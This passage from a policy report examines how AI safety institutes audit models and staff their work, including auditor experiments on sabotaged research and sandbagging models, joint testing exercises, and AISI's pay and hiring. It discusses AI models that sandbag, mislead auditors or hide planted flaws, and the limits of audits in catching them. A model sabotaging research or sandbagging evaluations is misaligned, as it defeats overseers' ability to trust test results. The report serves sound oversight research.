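*Guessing would give 50% in the first column of figures. Results from Shenoy and colleagues.*

With only ten research questions, chance could explain the differences between people and models, though it is less likely to explain the gap in identifying flaws. The people also used AI assistants that were older than the two models in the table.

Auditors also did not make full use of the two AI audits supplied with each project. Taking the better diagnosis of each flaw from the two would have scored about 33%, but the auditors averaged 22%. They could not know which of the AI's suggestions were right, and sorting good leads from bad ones may be the human skill that matters most here. Finding flaws independently matters too, since people fully identified one flaw that every AI model missed. Thirteen of the 33 planted flaws were not fully identified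 by any human or AI.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI research system that saves a record of every step. Some reviewers could question an audit agent with access to this record, while others had only the finished paper and the code. Reviewers with the agent reported findings that matched planted errors at nine times the rate of the others.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the fuller record. Queen and colleagues were also testing their own product, on errors they had inserted into its results. In the Redwood study, an expert designed whole projects to mislead, which is closer to what an inspector should fear from a hostile company. For ordinary mistakes, though, requiring developers to keep complete, searchable records might help inspectors more than extra training would.

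### When several institutes test the same system

Two competent teams can test the same system and reach different results, even when no model or researcher is deceptive. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run joint exercises to find out why. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and according to NIST, members discussed how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on testing in different languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

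The third exercise, by the network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes how AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking challenges while varying the settings. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. Making the answers more random lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate most, so the staff who chose the challenges influenced the score more than those who adjusted the settings.

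Chance also affected the results. One model solved 45 of the 79 challenges in the easier set on some attempts but failed them on others. Two equally skilled teams that ran each challenge once could therefore have reached different results on many of them. Running each challenge five times reduced the uncertainty, but running it ten times reduced it only a little further.

The models gained almost nothing from token budgets above one million. An institute that had therefore set its standard limit at one million tokens would now badly underestimate GPT-6.2 Astra, which used many times that number on Zero Energy.

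In another part of the exercise, staff annotators judged how agents responded to requests involving fraud or private information, and sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run. Some gave a pass or a fail where others marked the case as impossible to assess. They also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A written rule agreed before the test would settle that question, but technical training wouldn't.

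Two AI models judged the same runs. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators, and they classed a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. The annotators also disagreed with each other, so some of these differences may not be the models' mistakes.

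The exercise doesn't show how much of the variation between institutes comes from their staff, because the institutes shared tasks and annotation guides. Teams that had to choose their own tasks, build their own harnesses and write their own scoring rules would probably differ more. An inspectorate could measure this variation by giving two of its teams the same model and question, and keeping them apart until both had reported.

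### Assistants for nuclear inspectors

Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, is developing an AI assistant called Inspecta for nuclear inspectors. Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues (2022), in *Inspecta 1.0*, drew up its requirements from IAEA publications and interviews with former inspectors, looking for tasks that were tedious, difficult or prone to human error, such as reading the numbers on seals. Starting from inspectors' complaints seems better than starting from what the technology does well. *Inspecta Technical Report*, by Smartt, Elliott and colleagues, describes an assistant that also has robotic functions and could take over some hazardous work.

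Researchers at Sandia have also studied how a machine's wrong answers affect people doing visual search tasks. Some kinds of error harmed people's performance more than others, and the amount of harm depended on the machine's overall accuracy. Imperfect models could still help people decide. But users of very accurate models sometimes missed subtle, important errors, and users' expertise affected how they responded.

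The same thing could happen to an auditor who has watched an AI reviewer give a hundred good answers. An inspectorate could prepare recruits by planting a few wrong answers in their AI assistant's output and checking who notices. Some of the errors would need to be subtle, because a recruit who catches only absurd ones hasn't learned much about when to trust the assistant.

### Honest readings in Gujarat

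All these experiments measured whether auditors could find a problem. In practice, an auditor may find one and prefer not to report it. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Incompetent measurement would have produced errors in both directions rather than a cluster of readings just below the limit.

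The trial covered 473 factories over two years. For a random half of them, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

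The auditors came from the existing market, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better qualified people. However, the trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The audits were also much easier to check than AI audits, because a second person could repeat a measurement at the same chimney and compare the two numbers. Two AI audits may differ even when both are honest, for example because one auditor was better at elicitation or luckier, so paying for agreement could encourage auditors to copy one another.

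Private AI auditors today also depend on contracts with the companies they check. If their reports were too favourable, more training might not help. Gujarat's central fund for paying auditors and its random assignment of them would be easier to copy than its back-checks, which would require more specialists. Random assignment would have to be limited to auditors with the relevant expertise, so that a biologist isn't assigned a network security audit.

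Incentives may also have affected the Redwood study, where auditors earned nothing extra for catching sabotage. Nobody knows how much harder a bonus would have made them look, or how many more innocent projects they would have accused. An inspectorate that paid only for discoveries would encourage false alarms, so any bonus should depend on accuracy in both guilty and innocent cases.

### A trial of training

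No experiment has yet randomly assigned trained and untrained AI inspectors to cases with known answers. Most existing games had only one or a few teams, and they leave out much of an inspector's job. The auditors always received the access the rules promised, whereas a real company may delay, withhold documents or send a lawyer to the interview. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find, while Taylor and colleagues think that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident.

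A useful trial would take recruits with similar technical backgrounds and randomly assign half of them to an inspection course taught by experienced instructors. The other half would spend the same number of weeks studying the manuals and working on open-weight models with AI assistants. The trial would cost less if the second group did nothing, but it couldn't then show whether the course itself had helped or just the extra time with models.

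Both groups would then inspect the same six mock companies. Three would have one serious planted flaw each, such as a concealed training run, a tamer model submitted for testing or a distorted safety study. The other three would be innocent but untidy, as real companies are. Actors playing the staff would answer questions truthfully in some cases and evasively in others, and would volunteer nothing. Both groups would have the same tools and pay, and the people scoring the reports would not know who had taken the course.

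The trial would need about 40 recruits in each group. With three flawed cases per person, each group would have 120 chances to find a flaw. Because one person's results tend to resemble each other, those 120 might be equivalent to about 100 independent chances. The Redwood auditors fully identified planted flaws 17% of the time, and 100 independent chances per group is just enough to give the trial a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement to 34%. If each inspection took one day, the cases would take 480 working days, not counting the course or the actors' time.

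The main results would be the share of flaws each group fully identified and the share of innocent companies it accused. If a course raised both equally, it would only have made inspectors more suspicious. The organisers should repeat the test about six months later with newer models to see which skills had lasted.

Most institutes could not train eighty recruits at once, but the OPCW trained more than that in its first year. Nine recruits from each of the nine participants in the third joint exercise would be enough. The participants would have to use identical cases and keep them secret until the last recruit had finished.

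## How AI institutes recruit, pay and keep their staff

AISI, the best-funded government institute of its kind, has only a little over 100 technical staff and competes for them with companies that can pay several times as much. The British government has let it hire faster and pay more than most civil service teams, but many of its recruits get only temporary posts.

### Who works at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year, according to its *About* page, and has policy, operations and strategy teams as well as technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 100, but that figure probably excludes the non-technical teams. Staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, who led the red team in May 2026, was 25 and had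 decided against working in San Francisco's technology industry after studying at Harvard.

AISI's leaders in mid-2026 came from much the same places. The interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the chief technology officer had led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI's leadership therefore included some of the former insiders that an inspectorate needs.

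In October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight openings in fields including cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and alignment. At least four were invitations to express interest in a possible future job. One of these, *Expression of Interest*, sought researchers who could work out how to control AI agents and investigate their misbehaviour more than a year ahead, and whose ideas did not fit any existing AISI team. Such invitations are an inexpensive way to find people for a speciality that hardly exists yet.

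Testing models before release probably takes a fairly small part of the staff's time. AISI's parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If each took 36 person-weeks, the figure used earlier for a test in four risk fields, 30 models would take about 26 person-years, or about a quarter of one year's work for 100 people. The rest of the staff's time must go on research, building tests, and work for other parts of government.

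### Hiring without open competition

The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which is slow. AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help in 2024.

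Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already allowed the Commission to excuse an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justified it. In its business case, AISI's department argued mainly that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

Approving each exception separately would also have been slow, so the Commission piloted Class Approvals. A Class Approval covers several appointments of an agreed type, so a department can get approval before it knows whom it will appoint and does not have to ask about each person. In return, AISI accepted limits on which kinds of role it could fill this way and on how it chose people, who had to pass both technical and behavioural interviews. It also had to report the details of each appointee regularly. After monitoring how AISI used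 the pilot, the Commission raised the number of exceptions AISI could make, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other bodies.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* names 15 people whom AISI appointed in this way between April and October 2025, all to temporary posts of 24 months. They included research and software engineers, the head of testing, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. The list leaves out anyone below a senior pay threshold and anyone whose name is confidential, so it doesn't show what share of AISI's staff were appointed this way.

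Candidates hired under the exception are still assessed, but without a competition. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* describes the usual process for technical jobs as a CV and a short statement, one or two skills tests (such as a take-home coding task), and two to four interviews. Without a competition, the public has no assurance that the institute hired the best available candidate, and a young institute that hires quickly may hire its staff's friends. Publishing the names of senior staff is a partial check on this.

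Short appointments also make it hard to get security clearance for staff from abroad. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but the usual clearances require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. An engineer who moves from California on a 24-month appointment would typically become eligible for clearance at about the time the appointment ends. Not every job needs vetting, but the work that depends most on secret information, such as judging whether a model could help a real weapons programme, is the hardest to give to a newcomer from abroad.

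### The pay gap

Most of AISI's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. A large part of that is a "technical allowance" on top of ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. AISI pays pension contributions of 28.97% on the base salary only, which comes to about £21,600 a year at the top level. The same rate on the full salary would come to about £42,000.

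These totals have not risen recently. A 2025 AISI advertisement, preserved in IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer*, gave the same range for each level from 3 to 6. Base pay at Level 6 has since risen from £68,770 to £74,605, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount, so staff gained only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

AI inspectors are usually compared with weapons inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers.

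| Job | Yearly pay in dollars |
|---|---|
| IAEA or OPCW inspector | 80,000 to 130,000 |
| AI security specialist at a London bank | 113,000 to 128,000 |
| AISI technical staff | 87,000 to 195,000 |
| Senior engineer at a frontier developer | 500,000 to 3 million |

*The first and last rows are from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Pounds are converted at $1.345, the rate implied by The New York Times' figures for AISI's top salary.*

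Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no source for their figures, so they are best treated as approximate. International inspectors generally pay no national income tax on their salaries, so their pay is worth more than the same salary taxed. The $3 million at the top end presumably includes company shares. Even so, the bottom of the developers' range is more than two and a half times the most AISI pays anyone except its senior leaders. The New York Times reports that recruiting is a challenge for AISI and that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join.

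The bank in the table is Lloyds Banking Group, whose advertisement *AI Security Specialist* (August 2026) offered £84,051 to £95,000 in London, almost exactly the same as AISI's Level 4. One advertisement proves little, but it suggests that AISI pays roughly the going rate for people who defend ordinary computer networks. The pay gap is limited to people who could work on frontier models, so an inspectorate should expect to fill its posts for security engineers long before those for former model builders.

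AISI could afford to pay its technical staff more. If all 100 earned the maximum of £145,000 plus pension, they would cost about £17 million a year before employer taxes, or a quarter of the budget. Paying them $500,000 each would cost about £37 million, which would be difficult but possible. Paying them $3 million each would cost over three times the entire budget. So AISI doesn't match the lower part of the developers' pay range mostly because of the government's view of what a civil servant should earn.

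People join AISI despite the low pay because it offers early access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines, a chance to publish, and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Some staff call the job a "tour of duty", which conveys its appeal but also the problem that their stay is temporary. Low pay also filters applicants. Someone who gives up a much higher salary to test models for the government probably cares about doing it well, which is what an inspectorate wants. They are also likely to be young or already rich, and to think AI is very dangerous. If all the staff share that view of AI, they might be too ready to interpret a strange result as sinister, as the team in the sandbagging game did.

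### Work that depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile its access became in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, a long delay for a body that sometimes has less than a week to do its work. For example, it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

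Losing access to pre-release models would hurt AISI's recruitment as well as its testing. This access is near the top of the list of what AISI offers applicants, and it is one of the few benefits that a university or a developer's competitors can't match. A researcher who joined to work with these models and then couldn't would have little reason to stay for a fraction of industry pay.

It is unclear how much AISI sees beyond the models themselves. The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models, but AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if some companies describe their methods only in general terms. Staff who came from OpenAI and DeepMind would then matter even more, because they can guess much of what the companies leave out, though their knowledge gradually becomes outdated.

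The government keeps adding to AISI's work. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham told MPs the same day that independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Any AISI staff placed there would work alongside lab employees who earn several times as much.

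HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October but did not say what period it covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget by about 60%. The same package also pays for a £100 million biosecurity laboratory and a £70 million centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities. Both will need biologists and security engineers who understand AI, so they will compete with AISI for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, though they also want the institute to take on the new task of helping British audit firms grow.

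### Washington's smaller institute

CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. An inspectorate covering five developers would need about 34 people for testing alone, according to the earlier estimate. If each cost as much as AISI's best-paid engineers, they would take up $7.6 million of CAISSI's budget, leaving $2.4 million for computing, security, management and all other staff.

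Turnover may be a worse staffing problem for the centre than money. In April 2026, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting as director alongside his own job. Other staff have also left. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

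Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right about the money, but the arrangement looks bad for recruitment, because a government institute that can't match private salaries needs other ways to attract staff, and the chance to publish honest results is one of the best it has.

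OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may want a competent tester, and it may also prefer a single federal tester to many state regulators. But an inspectorate whose budget depends on lobbying by the companies it tests has a conflict of interest, regardless of whom it hires.

### Brussels and the smaller institutes

The EU's AI Office can compel developers to give it access to their models, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill and can hire people they dislike. It can also borrow staff and appoint outside experts, which lets it grow and shrink with its caseload more easily than AISI can. The costs it recovers from companies that break the rules would help it hire more people but not pay them more, because the money doesn't change the EU's salary scales.

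The members of the Office's scientific panel all began their two-year terms together, so unless the Commission renews a good number of them, the Office will lose most or all of its standing advisers in the same week of 2028. AISI's temporary posts mostly avoid this problem because its 15 published appointments started at different times over about half a year and will end at different times.

Small institutes need fewer staff because they use what larger ones have built. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help, and several of them use AISI's Inspect software. In a recent example, AISI's chief technology officer went to Australia to meet government leaders in 2025, and the country opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Singapore depends less on others because it built its own testing platform, Moonshot, but it has to keep engineers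 to maintain it.

Borrowing a testing tool saves an institute months of engineering, but the institute also inherits the tool's flaws. If ten institutes run the same test on a model with the same software and all miss the same ability, their agreement will look like strong evidence that the model lacks it. An institute with only a dozen engineers might therefore do best to use the common software as it is and have its staff specialise in something the other institutes lack, such as testing in its own country's languages.

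### How many people could do the work

Britain's AI assurance industry supports about 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, according to a government report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is about £80,000 per job, which has to cover profits as well as wages, so average pay is probably below £80,000, less than AISI pays at Level 4. People who could earn $500,000 at a frontier developer must be a very small minority of these potential inspectors.

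The industry ranges from think tanks to companies that check ordinary business software. Most of its staff would be useful for examining records and procedures, but few have probably tried to elicit a dangerous ability from an unreleased model, because few have had access to one. A more useful survey would count the people who have led such a test in the past year, and how many of them would consider working for a government. The worldwide total may be in the hundreds, though nobody seems to have counted.

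### Moving between institutes and developers

Some movement is necessary, because developers train most of the people who understand frontier models. It causes different problems depending on the direction.

People who arrive from a developer may still own shares in it and feel loyal to it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and is now its chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At those values, £10,000 of shares would have grown to more than £2 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

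Few engineers would give up their shares for a two-year job. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise that would ban lead auditors from holding shares and require everyone else to disclose theirs. This seems fair for someone who writes testing software, but it is much less comfortable for a junior tester who discovers something that could halve the value of their own shares.

Moves from an institute to a developer are harder to police than moves the other way. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, perhaps without noticing. After the move, the evaluator could use knowledge of the institute's tests to help the new employer train a model to pass them. Matt Clifford, who designed Britain's AI strategy, took a role at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He resigned from ARIA in September after an MP raised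 a conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). ARIA doesn't inspect anyone, so a conflict of interest there matters less than it would at AISI, but it still took an MP's complaint to resolve this one.

A cooling-off period would be more predictable. It could bar evaluators from joining a developer they had tested until six months after leaving the institute. If large tests last only about four months, as in the earlier example, most of what the leaver knew about current tests would be out of date by then. Knowledge of the institute's general approach would last longer. An unpaid ban would deter recruits, because they could not join their most likely next employers for half a year. A paid ban would cost at most £72,500 per person in salary. Even if 25 people a year left AISI for developers, the total would be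 about £1.8 million, less than 3% of its annual budget.

AISI has had a good deal of turnover in its leadership. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced Oliver Ilott as its head. By the end of November 2026, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* with that title (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The person who was chief scientist in mid-2026 had left the post by then, and in October AISI was inviting interest in the job of research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons.

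AISI kept some of Leung's knowledge by making her vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Both this role and her other new post, at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, are part-time. An institute could offer similar part-time work to departing engineers, such as two days a month explaining old tests to new staff, as long as they hadn't joined a developer.

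### Special pay and fixed terms

Paying more to a few people with scarce skills is probably the best-value remedy. If AISI paid 20 former model builders about £370,000 ($500,000) each instead of £145,000, it would spend an extra £4.5 million a year, roughly 7% of its budget. Higher pay would also help independence, because someone who is well paid now has less need to please a future employer. But it would cause resentment. AISI's technical staff already earn far more than civil servants on the same base salary, and a minister would have to explain why a tester earns more than the prime minister. A non-profit outside the civil service could avoid that argument.

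Fixed terms made AISI's rapid hiring possible, and they suit people who would never take a permanent government job. But two years is very short. If everyone served exactly two years and the institute replaced leavers at a steady rate, half the staff would leave each year and the average person would have been there for one year. In the earlier example of a 34-person inspectorate, mentoring 17 newcomers a year would take the equivalent of more than four full-time senior posts, and no mentor would have been there longer than two years.

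A four-year term would halve turnover and double average experience. AISI's temporary staff may stay longer than their approvals suggest, since they can compete for permanent posts like anyone else. But they would still spend their second year not knowing whether they would keep their jobs, just when they have become most useful and developers are most likely to try to hire them. It would be better to decide after one year whether they can stay.

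### Borrowed staff

Secondment avoids the salary problem because the home employer usually keeps paying the person's salary. The Civil Service Commission's list has two British examples from 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, borrowed 12 lawyers from law firms for five to eight months each. The Foreign Office borrowed four professors for two years.

The lawyers are the closer parallel to engineers on loan from AI developers, since competition law firms presumably also defend companies against the Authority. Lawyers' professional duties give some protection against misuse of what they learn, but AI engineers have no equivalent. Borrowing from developers would also repeat UNSCOM's mistake of letting the lender control the inspector's career. Loans from security companies, chip-testing laboratories or financial auditors would carry less risk, although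 some of those firms have developers as clients. A five-month loan would also be too short for a newcomer to complete the IAEA's introductory course.

Professors on two-year loans are better in both respects. They have time to learn the job, and they go back to an employer that doesn't sell AI models. They can also train the next recruits, which no other remedy does. AISI has more than £15 million for research grants, which it can use to keep a connection with academics who don't want to move. Secrecy is the drawback, because academics build careers on publication, while AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some academics will also have research funding or free computing from a developer, which an inspectorate would need to ask about.

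### Shared rosters and contractors

A roster lets an inspectorate use rare specialists without paying them a permanent salary, as UNMOVIC's did. Several countries could share one, which would help small institutes most. Scheduling would be harder than it usually was for weapons inspectors, who could spread factory visits over a year. When a major model is released, every institute on the roster would want the same virologist in the same week. The institutes could save effort by running a single joint test, but they would then lose one of the few available checks on quality, which is whether independent teams reach the same result. Roster members also remember only their own cases, so permanent staff have to keep the records and notice when a new problem resembles an earlier one.

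Contracting out avoids the salary limit and doesn't add to headcount. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify assurance firms that meet requirements AISI helps to write, which would give the government a list of approved suppliers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. AISI's best-paid engineers cost about $224,000 a year each, including pensions, so 36 person-weeks of their time costs around $190,000, excluding computing, management and building the tests. Contractors are therefore likely to cost more, but an inspectorate pays for them only when it needs them.

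The independence of contractors is doubtful because the firms that are good at testing frontier models got good by working for the developers, who remain their largest customers or could become so. An inspectorate could bar a firm from testing any company that had paid it in the previous two years, but there are so few capable firms that this might leave none. It is safer to contract out the building of a test than the judgement of its result. SpecterOps, for example, helped AISI build Zero Energy without needing to know which company's model would be the first to break in. The inspectorate should own the code and design notes, since otherwise it will have to pay for them again the next time it needs the test.
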